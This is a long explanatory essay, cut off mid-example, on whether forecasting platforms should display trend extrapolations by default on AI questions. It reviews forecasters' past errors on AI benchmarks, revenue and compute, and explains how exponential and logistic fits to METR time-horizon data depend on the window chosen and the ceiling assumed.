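# Should forecasting tournaments show forecasters trend extrapolations on AI questions by default?

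## What does it mean to show a trend extrapolation by default?

In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities or quantities for future events, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. Many tournament questions now concern artificial intelligence, such as the top score on some benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for testing AI systems) or the revenue of the leading AI companies. Several of these quantities have a series of past values, and anyone with a spreadsheet can make a trend extrapolation by fitting a curve to those values and extending it. A platform would show extrapolations by default if it put one on the page of every AI question, so that forecasters saw it without asking.

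It is unclear whether showing trend extrapolations by default would improve forecasts. No randomised trial appears to have tested trend displays on AI questions. The main experiments in which tournaments showed people a statistical model's forecast, including the 2018 and 2019 trials of the US Hybrid Forecasting Competition, used geopolitical and economic questions.

### From question to score

Metaculus' *What will be the best score by an AI* (2025), a question on the forecasting site, has the usual form. Forecasters predicted the highest score any AI system would reach by the end of 2025 on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult academic questions. The question was open from 18 March to 31 December 2025, and its page listed fourteen forecasters. Because the answer is a number, each forecaster enters a probability distribution by dragging a slider to reshape a curve, making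 it higher over the scores they consider more likely. The crowd's median was 64.6%, and half of its probability lay between 50.6% and 75.1%.

Forecasters can change their answer until the question closes, and Metaculus encourages them to update when news arrives. The site's aggregate forecast is the median of the standing forecasts, with more weight on recent ones. In an example from its FAQ, three people forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, so the aggregate is 60%. When the person at 60% withdraws, it drops to 50%. Metaculus pools forecasts because people have different information and different biases, and the biases mostly offset one another. It says this works only if the whole group isn't biased in the same direction, and much of the argument over trend displays depends on whether that condition holds.

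Many tournaments score probabilities with the Brier score, which Honner (2023), in *Scoring Rules and the Brier Score*, describes as a measure of the error in a forecast, so lower is better. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. For example, the crowd's lower quartile in the exam question implies a 75% chance that the top score would exceed 50.6%. This forecast would receive (1 − 0.75)² = 0.0625 if the top score exceeded that mark and (0 − 0.75)² = 0.5625 if it fell short. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question receives 0.25 each time.

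Some researchers add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* uses that version, so a person who is 80% confident and right 80% of the time scores 0.32 instead of 0.16 on the scale above. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes logarithmic scores instead. Under both squared-error and logarithmic rules, a forecaster does best on average by reporting the probability they actually believe.

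### What the page can show, and when

A platform could show the latest value, a history chart, a fitted line, or a model forecast beside a question. These options differ in how much work they leave to the reader.

One example is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. The research organisation METR publishes the best-known series. Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR* (2025), a question on a site where people bet play money, gave the latest value as 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate, for OpenAI's GPT-5. A history chart would add the earlier records, plotted by date, and stop at the last one. A fitted line would continue to the question's date. With a doubling every seven months, for instance, it would reach about 8 hours at the end of August 2026. A model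 forecast would add the uncertainty, perhaps as an interval (with invented figures, 8 hours and an 80% chance of between 5 and 13) or as a probability for each possible answer.

If forecasters see only a trend line, with no uncertainty range, they have to decide for themselves how far the actual value might be from it. Two forecasters who both accept 8 hours as the central guess could still give "more than 12 hours" a 5% chance and a 30% chance, which would earn them different scores.

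Manifold's page showed more than the latest value but less than a fitted line. Below the current record, it listed the growth rates implied by three of the answer boundaries. Reaching 6 hours by the deadline would mean a doubling about every nine months, 8 hours every seven months, and 12 hours every 5.3 months. For example, going from 2 hours 17 minutes to 8 hours multiplies the horizon by 3.5, which is 1.8 doublings, and almost thirteen months divided by 1.8 gives seven. Readers could use these rates to turn their own beliefs about growth into a forecast, but the page did not mark any of the three as the expected rate.

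The platform also has to decide whether and when forecasters see the extrapolation. The platform can show it from the start, only when they click a button, or only after they enter a first forecast, which they can then revise. Or the organisers can hide it from forecasters and include it only when they combine the forecasts. For example, if the crowd median is 60% and the extrapolation is 80%, putting a quarter of the weight on the extrapolation makes the combined forecast 65%.

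Metaculus has already faced much the same choice about whether to show the crowd's forecast. It hides that forecast for a while after a question opens so that the earliest entries do not bias later ones, and users can choose to keep it hidden. Its staff evidently think that seeing a number can bias forecasters towards it. Metaculus also excludes bots' forecasts from its aggregates by default.

### What forecasting projects show now

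The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is more an expert panel than a tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same selected people every month, mainly to learn what they believe, though it also offers prizes for accuracy. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) covers 339 experts, 60 superforecasters (people selected for unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments) and 1,400 members of the public. Respondents get background text and historical baseline data. For FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, the baseline was the 19% that OpenAI's o4-mini had scored by April 2025. Respondents also got a link to a dashboard where Epoch AI, the research group that developed the benchmark, tracks scores by date.

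Some LEAP baselines did not come from a data series. For example, no official source reports what share of American ride-hailing trips driverless cars provide, so the researchers divided Waymo's roughly 36,000 daily rides by an estimated total of 13.6 million and showed 0.27%. A trend can't be extrapolated from a single figure, and a platform that wanted an extrapolation on every AI question would soon run into questions like this one.

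Even a single baseline number can be wrong or become outdated. Panelists forecasting the share of US work hours that generative AI would assist saw a baseline of 2%. A later version of the underlying paper gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use its midpoint, 4.1%. The baseline for AI time horizons became outdated even faster. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a LEAP survey opened on 20 April 2026 with a baseline of 1.5 hours for the length of tasks that AI completes with 80% success. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. A trend line fitted on the opening day would have needed refitting before the survey closed.

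AI Digest's annual survey also gives forecasters current figures, and Epoch AI's review of the 2025 round found signs that people reasoned from them. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, was 55% when the survey opened and about 72% after OpenAI announced its o3 model. The organisers updated their reference numbers only several weeks after release, and some of the lower forecasts started from the older figure. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives leaderboard counts showing that 138 of 413 forecasters had answered before o3.

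The revenue question had a similar fault. Its baseline of $4.7 billion a year for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined relied on an August figure for OpenAI. Epoch AI puts the true total at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents seem to have multiplied the baseline by two or three. Tripling the old figure gives about $14 billion, and tripling the better one gives about $19 billion. The outcome was $30.4 billion, so the outdated baseline explains only part of their underestimate.

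On Metaculus, the background is mostly text. The site's checklist for approving questions calls for two paragraphs, or about 100 words, of context and allows for some of it going out of date. No item on the checklist concerns charts or trends. The 2026 page for *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks before September 2026?* showed the crowd's medians, such as 87.4 for the computer-use benchmark OSWorld Verified, and a list of "key factors", including news that a new model had raised a score.

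Good Judgment Open, another platform, gave forecasters even less. Its question *What will be the level of accuracy achieved by the first prize winner* (2025) was about a competition on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles. Forecasters could read in the background text that humans had collectively scored 100% and AI systems far less, but to see the actual scores they had to follow a link to the organisers' leaderboard and filter its chart. The page's graph over time showed the crowd's own probabilities rather than AI scores. The seventeen forecasters still did well enough, and their final aggregate put 54% on the correct range, 20% to 30%.

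### The case on each side

One argument for showing a trend extrapolation by default is that forecasters have often underestimated AI progress, and some seem not to have looked at the trend. Epoch AI suggests this as one reason why the median forecast for Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, was 62% when the result was 82%. Other forecasters try to extrapolate but get the arithmetic wrong. In the comments on Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026*, one trader divided an expected 19 hours by the current record of 4 hours 49 minutes, took the base-2 logarithm, got 1.98, and asked whether this meant a doubling time of under three months. Another trader explained that it meant about two doublings in a year, or one every six months. Showing the extrapolation on the question page would save forecasters this arithmetic and give those who know little about a benchmark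 a sensible starting point.

The case against showing a trend line by default is that the line may be wrong, and every forecaster would see the same one. Growth can speed up, or it can slow as a series nears a ceiling, such as 100% on a benchmark, which is called saturation. In a 2026 listing, the Metaculus crowd expected a top ARC-AGI-2 score of 96.5 before 2027; a straight line through a period of rapid gains would soon run past 100. People also tend to stay too close to a number they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring. If a whole crowd relies on the same source, its forecasts become alike and their errors no longer cancel out, which is called herding.

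Herding can make the median forecast less accurate even when individual forecasts improve on average. Suppose the true value will be 70, and five people would have forecast 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90. Their median is exactly right. If they see a trend line that points to 50 and each moves halfway towards it, their forecasts become 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70. The average individual error falls from 12 points to 10, but the median is now 10 points too low. If the line had pointed to 70, moving halfway towards it would have reduced the average error and left the median unchanged.

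### Why the default matters more than the option

Both arguments apply more strongly to a default than to an option, because most people use what they are shown. According to Murphy and colleagues, the median LEAP expert spent 44 minutes on a survey of five or six questions. That is around eight minutes a question, including the time to write a rationale. The median member of the public took 29 minutes and the median superforecaster 90. These figures are probably too low, because the timer stopped whenever someone left the page to look something up, but forecasters still had little time to open a link and fit curves to the data.

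If forecasters had to click a button to see the trend, those who already think in trends would presumably click it, and those who most need the reminder would not. But low uptake also limits the harm from an error in the chart, because only a few forecasters see it and the rest of the crowd can dilute its effect. An error in a default reaches everyone, as when LEAP's question on work hours gave every respondent a 2% baseline that was about half the later estimate.

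## How wrong have forecasters been about AI, and in which direction?

Forecasters have usually underestimated AI benchmark scores and company revenue, sometimes by a wide margin, as the usual case for a default trend line assumes. But their errors on computing power and other inputs have gone in both directions, and one group forecast about three times as much public concern about AI as there turned out to be.

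### Benchmark scores from 2021 to 2025

In 2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts on four benchmarks through Hypermind, a crowd-forecasting platform. One was MATH, a set of maths contest problems. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the forecasters expected the best score by June 2022 to be 12.7%, but it was 50.3%. Steinhardt did no better. In *AI forecasting one year in*, he wrote that even if the software had let him enter a more flexible forecast, he thought it 90% likely that the result would have been above his 95th percentile. Hypermind's interface also limited how wide some forecast distributions could be, which may explain part of the crowd's overconfidence.

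A year later, Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) scored the Hypermind group alongside Metaculus users, participants in a 2022 tournament, and Steinhardt himself. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt were the best calibrated (their stated probabilities best matched what happened), and the Hypermind forecasters were the worst. Machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved by the second year, but superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

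That 2022 tournament was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, on threats to humanity such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 superforecasters and subject experts, who made their forecasts between June and October. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Four of these were about AI's performance on particular tests, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to the actual results.

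| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups gave less than even odds to all four outcomes, and superforecasters gave less than 10% to three of them. This pattern suggests error more strongly than a single miss would, because events given a 10% chance should occur one time in ten.

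The climate questions in the same tournament count against the idea that these forecasters simply distrust new technology, because superforecasters and climate experts both expected more progress than occurred. Superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and climate experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, and experts expected 0.60 million. The machines captured 0.01 million.

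In both fields, the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Across all 38 questions, the two groups scored about the same, and neither group's members, taken individually, beat a simple extrapolation of the current trend. The AI experts may have known something the superforecasters didn't, or they may have shared the climate experts' optimism about their own field and been lucky that AI did advance quickly, but four questions are too few to distinguish these explanations.

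### Better forecasts for 2025, worse ones for 2026

AI Digest recruited most of the 421 respondents to its 2025 survey through its newsletter and its posts on X, so they were people who already followed AI. Nearly three-quarters reported some professional or academic experience in the field, though most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results:

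| Quantity | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| Cybench | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

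RE-Bench consists of open-ended machine-learning problems, scored on a scale where 1 is the level of human experts. The last column covers the 111 to 149 people per question who also entered a valid range that they were 80% sure contained the outcome. If people judge their uncertainty well, about 80% of their ranges should contain the outcome. On three of the five benchmarks, slightly more than 80% did, which suggests the ranges were a little too wide. The OSWorld percentage may overstate how well forecasters did, because Epoch AI first recorded the outcome as 66.3% and corrected it later. Revenue was the only question on which a large share of respondents gave ranges too narrow to include the result.

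The near-perfect FrontierMath median was partly luck. The median forecast was around 30% below the eventual score among people who answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model, and around 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. These errors offset each other when the organisers pooled the two groups. The RE-Bench forecast may have been slightly too low, because the outcome comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks rival models might have scored higher if someone had tested them.

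On Cybench, some respondents expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores on hacking tasks because the scores could attract scrutiny. Similar reasoning may have affected forecasts of OpenAI's risk ratings. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high, and it did. Epoch AI puts more weight on another explanation, that respondents wrongly doubted models could give much help to people without expert training. Respondents did better on the cybersecurity and model autonomy ratings. They gave increases a 60% and 65% chance respectively, and both ratings rose.

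Respondents who expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030 made higher benchmark forecasts than the rest, but their accuracy was about the same.

Forecasts for 2026 have been much less accurate. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it, as did Todd, a member of LEAP, the monthly expert panel. In August 2025 Todd predicted a top FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts. The top score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, Todd predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but AI had scored 53% by the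 end of 2025.

FrontierMath is a rare case where two groups forecast the same quantity. AI Digest's respondents expected a score of 40% by the end of 2025. Months later, Todd and most of LEAP expected a lower score for a date a year later. AI Digest had shown its respondents a starting point of 24%, OpenAI's own measurement of o3, while LEAP had shown 19%. That five-point difference can't explain much of the gap. The rest probably has to do with who answered, since AI Digest's respondents volunteered out of interest in AI progress, while LEAP's organisers selected experts from many fields.

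In LEAP's survey of April and May 2026, the median forecast of time horizons for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Within weeks, METR's May figure of 3 hours 6 minutes had passed the public's forecast. The question is about the longest horizon achieved, so the final answer can't be lower than this. Todd had predicted 6 hours, and in October still thought this was on track.

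The same survey asked when AI would complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success. The median superforecaster answered 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. In 2022 the superforecasters had been the more sceptical group on AI. The 2022 forecasters were different people answering a different question, but a platform shouldn't assume that superforecasters will always be the group that underestimates AI progress.

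Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who finished third in the AI Digest survey, also underestimated AI progress. Cotra published predictions for 2026 in January, when the longest time horizon at 50% success was about five hours. By March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the software forecasts already looked much too conservative. In August, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scored Cotra's ten other predictions. By then, several AI systems had earned perfect marks at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, and mathematics in general was well ahead of the forecast. Video and logistics were roughly on schedule, and no AI was close to organising a 100-guest wedding alone. Overall, Cotra estimated that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted.

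Forecasters made their most extreme error on research mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the seven. Murphy and colleagues found that LEAP's experts were more hopeful in 2025, giving a median probability of 60% that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Todd had put the chance of a solution by December 2027 at 7%.

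In a LEAP survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the human standard on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting skill, by 2028. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) discusses the survey and warns against reading too much enthusiasm into that number. According to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), AI agents were probably level with skilled humans on the test by July 2026. The 2028 forecast could still turn out about right, since it was for AI to beat the human standard rather than match it.

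### Compute, spending and research papers

A tournament can ask about what goes into building AI systems as well as what they can do. In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 AI questions from Metaculus, with prize money, and 69 of them had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. To check for bias, Open Philanthropy (2023) looked at where the true value fell in the probability distribution of the crowd's last forecast on each question. If the crowd has no bias, the true values should fall evenly across the percentiles. If it expects too little progress, they should bunch near the top.

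Across all the questions, the true values were spread evenly over the crowd's forecast distributions because errors in opposite directions offset each other. Benchmark results tended to land high in those distributions, while measures of computing power and counts of new research papers tended to land low. Economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, were also slightly lower than expected, though by no more than chance could explain. The true value was more likely to fall below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th, so when the crowd was too optimistic, it was usually far too optimistic.

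The finding on compute is weaker than it sounds. Some of those questions were about the TOP500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers. These machines mostly run numerical simulations, and a few near the top have no graphics processors, the chips used to train most AI models. Paper counts over six months may reflect conference deadlines more than growth in the field. The crowd also did worse on these questions than on Metaculus' numerical questions in general, with an average logarithmic score of 0.701 against 2.17 (higher is better).

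Two smaller studies of Metaculus forecasts show no clear direction of error either. Open Philanthropy found no bias in forecasts by top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts on 34 earlier questions. It also cites a 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that the crowd had expected faster progress than occurred.

Forecasts about supercomputers were too high, but the 2022 tournament's forecasts for spending and algorithmic progress, the inputs that matter most to AI, were quite possibly too low. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* derives growth rates from participants' answers and compares them with estimates by Epoch AI. Superforecasters' answers implied that spending on the largest training runs would grow by 6.4% to 11% a year, and experts' by 5.7% to 19.5%. Epoch AI's range was 34% to 91.4%. On algorithmic progress, which lets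 developers get the same performance from less computing, superforecasters' answers implied that efficiency would improve by a factor of about 1.2 to 1.6 a year. Epoch AI's estimates ran from 1.6 to 4.5. Both sets of figures are estimates, so comparing them can't settle who was right.

### Revenue, work and public concern

AI companies' revenue has grown faster than nearly everyone forecast. AI Digest's respondents expected about half the actual figure for 2025, when revenue grew almost fivefold. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies were at $100 billion by July. *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually rapid progress, had the leading company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. In most other respects, events have moved at 70% to 90% of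 that scenario's pace.

Forecasters who correct for past underestimates can overshoot, as Todd may have done. Todd's median forecast was that revenue at the leading companies would reach $225 billion by the end of 2026, but by October that looked as if it might be too high.

Forecasts of AI use at work are harder to score because the 2% baseline shown to LEAP forecasters has been corrected to 4.1%. Most of them expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, which was too low, since Todd gives the actual figure as 5.7%. But 4% was double the baseline they saw, while 5.7% is 39% above the corrected one, so they probably expected too much growth.

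The public has worried less about AI than AI Digest's respondents predicted. When they answered, about 0.4% of Americans named computers or technology as the country's most important problem. The median respondent expected that share to rise to 2%, and some forecast more than 5%, often because they thought AI would soon displace workers. It rose to 0.625%. Epoch AI suspects that many respondents picked a small round number. Most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right.

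Some of the best-known predictions about AI have been too bold. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had resolved five predictions by September, and only one, about an Olympiad gold medal, had come true. The failures included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the most prominent claims it can find, so its success rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general. Todd judges company leaders less harshly, and thinks that what they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months. A prediction that comes true a year late can support either view, because the site counts it as a miss and Todd considers it slightly optimistic.

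### How much do these errors prove?

The failed forecasts provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. If the four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament had been unrelated, the superforecasters' probabilities would multiply to about a 1 in 32,000 chance that all four would happen, and the experts' to about 1 in 500. Under that assumption, both groups must have been badly wrong about something. But if a single cause decided all four outcomes, the chance of getting them together could be as high as the smallest of the four probabilities, which was 2.3% (1 in 43) for superforecasters and 8.6% (1 in 12) for experts. The right figure lies between these extremes, and probably well away from the first, because better language models raised the scores on all four tests.

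There is direct evidence that benchmarks move together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses models' scores on many tests to place them on one scale of capability, and Epoch AI notes that results on OSWorld and FrontierMath correlate with those on the other benchmarks in AI Digest's survey. Progress also sped up after 2024. Todd writes that it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster pace would last, so many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old and new trends. A forecaster who underestimated the speedup would have been too low on a dozen benchmarks at once.

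The questions also favour tasks on which AI has improved fastest. Tournaments need outcomes that someone can check, and developers can train models more easily on tasks with checkable answers. Cotra makes this point about the 2026 milestones, chosen partly because they were easy to specify. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports METR's latest tests, which include work that calls for judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Hardly any tournament questions have covered work of this kind, and forecasters might well have been too optimistic about it.

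Some of the apparent errors may come from the measurements. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the data behind AI forecasts, found that benchmarks and testing methods changed over time and that much of the record came from a few sources. For example, an update to OSWorld in July 2025 altered most of its tasks, so people who forecast its score at the start of the year were predicting results on a somewhat different test. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Missing a time horizon by a factor of two is therefore a larger error about AI ability at some task lengths than at others.

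Even with these discounts, a platform has good reason to expect crowd forecasts to be too low on capability questions with checkable scores. The size of the error is much harder to predict, and ranged from almost nothing on FrontierMath in 2025 to nearly 38 points on MATH in 2022. Revenue forecasts have followed the same pattern over two years. For compute and other inputs, the evidence doesn't support a correction in either direction, and too few questions on public opinion and work have resolved to establish one. Raising every median in AI Digest's 2025 survey by a fifth would have improved the forecasts for Cybench and revenue but worsened those for FrontierMath and public concern.

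## How is an AI trend extrapolated, and what does each method assume?

Anyone extrapolating a trend has to choose which scores to use, how far back to look, what shape of curve to fit and how much error to allow for. Informed people choose differently, and on AI questions their forecasts can differ from one another by more than the errors that a trend display is meant to correct.

### Finding the series and the records

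The series has to match the question. METR publishes time horizons at both 50% and 80% success. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the original paper, reported 80% horizons that were about a fifth as long as the 50% horizons but followed a similar trend. A platform that put the 50% series beside a question about 80% success would show roughly the right growth rate, but the horizons would be far too long.

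Most tournament questions are about the best score so far, so the usual next step is to put the models in order of release and keep only those that beat every earlier one. Eleven of the 14 models in METR's January 2026 dataset had set such a record. The list of records may have gaps, because nobody tests every model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns readers not to treat it as complete, and it still had no figures for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7 after its May 2026 update. Keeping only the records also favours models whose scores came out too high by chance over those whose scores came out too low.

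Past values can change too, because a time horizon is estimated from a fitted curve. METR has each model attempt a set of tasks several times and assumes that the model's chance of success on a task of length t is 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. In January, METR (2026) moved from 170 tasks to 228 and recalculated the horizons. GPT-5's rose from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. With older models lower and newer ones higher, the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, although most of the models were the same in both calculations.

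### How far back to look

METR fits an exponential curve to its records. If a quantity starts at y₀ and doubles every d months, its value after t months is

y(t) = y₀ × 2^(t/d).

An exponential trend assumes that the quantity grows by the same percentage in every period. This growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so anyone can fit it by taking the logarithm of each record and drawing the best line through the results.

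Suppose the horizon is now 5 hours. If it doubles every seven months, it will double 12/7 = 1.71 times in a year and reach 5 × 2^1.71, or about 16 hours. If it doubles every four months, it will double three times in a year and reach 40 hours. METR's data support both rates, and a faster one, depending on the fitting window, the stretch of past data used to fit the line.

| Models included | Doubling time | Where 5 hours would be after a year |
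|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 18 hours |
| 2023 onwards | 131 days | 34 hours |
| 2024 onwards | 89 days | 86 hours |

(METR rounds 196 days to seven months, though it is closer to six and a half, which is why the first row shows 18 hours instead of 16.)

A long window contains more models, so one odd result affects the trend less. But if progress sped up partway through, the fitted line averages the old and new rates, so its slope is too shallow for the present and near future. A short window can show a change of pace, but a few good releases can also look like one. When METR first noted that growth might have accelerated in 2024, only six data points supported the faster rate, according to *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026.

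People who study this series closely have not settled on which period to use for the trend. In *Timelines Forecast* (April 2025), Lifland and Jurkovic weighed a doubling time of 7 months for the whole period against 3.5 months since 2024 and 2.5 months for a related series based on SWE-bench Verified. They chose 4.5 months, with an 80% range from 2.5 to 9, because they considered the longer trends more robust but could not ignore the faster recent ones.

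Lifland later moved to a slower estimate and then back again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo had been using a median doubling time of 5.5 months, which Lifland cut to 4.5 and Kokotajlo to 4. They did so because METR's revised tasks implied faster growth, new models had stayed on the fast trend that began in 2024, and they had analyzed the existing data points further. Starting from 5 hours, the old median gives 23 hours after a year, Lifland's new one 32 and Kokotajlo's 40. Two colleagues with the same data would therefore put trend lines on the same question page that differ by 8 hours after a year.

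Others disagreed with both of them. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the doubling time during 2025 at roughly 3.5 months. *METR Time Horizons* expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027. It argued that growth had been fast because developers were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and that they can't keep expanding it at that rate once it takes up a sizeable share of their computing budget. A longer series would not resolve this disagreement, which is about whether the cause of the recent growth will last.

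### Which curve to fit

The simplest alternative to an exponential is a straight line, y(t) = a + bt, where a is the starting value and b is the gain per period. It assumes that a benchmark score rises by the same number of points each year. This may be good enough for a few months, but a rising line eventually passes 100%, the maximum score.

For scores with a maximum, forecasters often use a logistic curve, which is shaped like an S:

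y(t) = c / (1 + e^(−k(t − m))).

Here c is the ceiling, k sets the speed, and m is the date when the score reaches half the ceiling. Growth is nearly exponential at first, fastest at the midpoint, and slow near the top. This suits a benchmark with a few easy problems, many of middling difficulty and a few very hard ones. Rearranging the formula gives

ln(y / (c − y)) = k(t − m),

so a logistic curve also becomes a straight line on the right scale. When c is 100%, the left-hand side is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of problems solved to problems missed. The assumption is that this ratio is multiplied by the same factor in every period. Near the bottom of the scale, going from 2% to 4% is then about as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. Todd names a failure to appreciate this as one reason why the early forecasts were too low; Todd had been treating the rise from 2% to 4% as if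 it were like a rise from 10% to 12%.

Choosing the ceiling c is the hard part, because early scores contain almost no information about it. While y is small, c − y is close to c, so the curve is nearly exponential. The early data determine the growth rate k, but a low ceiling with an early midpoint fits them about as well as a high ceiling with a late one. Suppose a score has risen from 1% to 2% in one period. A logistic curve through those two points reaches 3.96% a period later if the ceiling is 100%, and 3.92% if the ceiling is 50%. Benchmarks aren't precise enough to detect that difference. Six periods after that, the first curve is at 74% and the second at 43%.

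METR gives the same reason for not fitting a logistic curve to time horizons. It has seen no slowdown, and when all the data come from before the curve starts to flatten, small changes in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

The ceiling therefore has to come from knowledge of the test. For example, Epoch AI cites estimates that 5% to 10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified are faulty, and the many models it has tested have solved 87% between them, so a ceiling around 90% is more sensible than 100%. RE-Bench has no natural maximum, but Epoch AI calculates a theoretical limit of 1.82 from estimates for each task. Some people in AI Digest's survey forecast scores above that limit, apparently without considering that there was one.

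Lifland and Jurkovic fitted a logistic curve to RE-Bench records in 2025. They assumed a ceiling of about 2.0, give or take 0.25, and the curve reached 1.5, the score they counted as saturation, in 2026. Moving the ceiling by 0.25 changed that date by around half a year. A shift of that size is tolerable in a forecast about the next decade but too large for a tournament question with a December deadline.

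Time horizons have no obvious ceiling, so the dispute is over whether they grow exponentially or faster. METR found that an exponential fitted the records from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Lifland and Jurkovic were less sure that growth would stay exponential. Leaving aside any help AI gives to AI research, Lifland put 45% on exponential growth, 45% on each doubling taking 10% less time than the last, and 10% on each taking 10% more. The argument for faster growth is that someone who can do a one-month project may need little extra skill to do a two-month one, whereas going from one hour to two may require new abilities. It is unclear whether this is true of AI.

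If the horizon starts at 5 hours and the first doubling takes four months, the three curves stay fairly close for a year and then separate:

| Each doubling takes | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% longer than the last | 33 hours | 150 hours |
| the same time | 40 hours | 320 hours |
| 10% less than the last | 53 hours | 2,100 hours |

Taken literally, the fastest-growing curve reaches infinity after 40 months. But for questions that close within a year, the choice between these curves matters less than the fitting window. Changing that window moved the forecast from 18 hours to 86.

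### A worked example with a ceiling

Extrapolating the top FrontierMath score to the end of September 2026 can depend heavily on a single starting value. The top score was 40.7% at the end of 2025. A year earlier it was 2%, or 24% if one counts OpenAI's o3.

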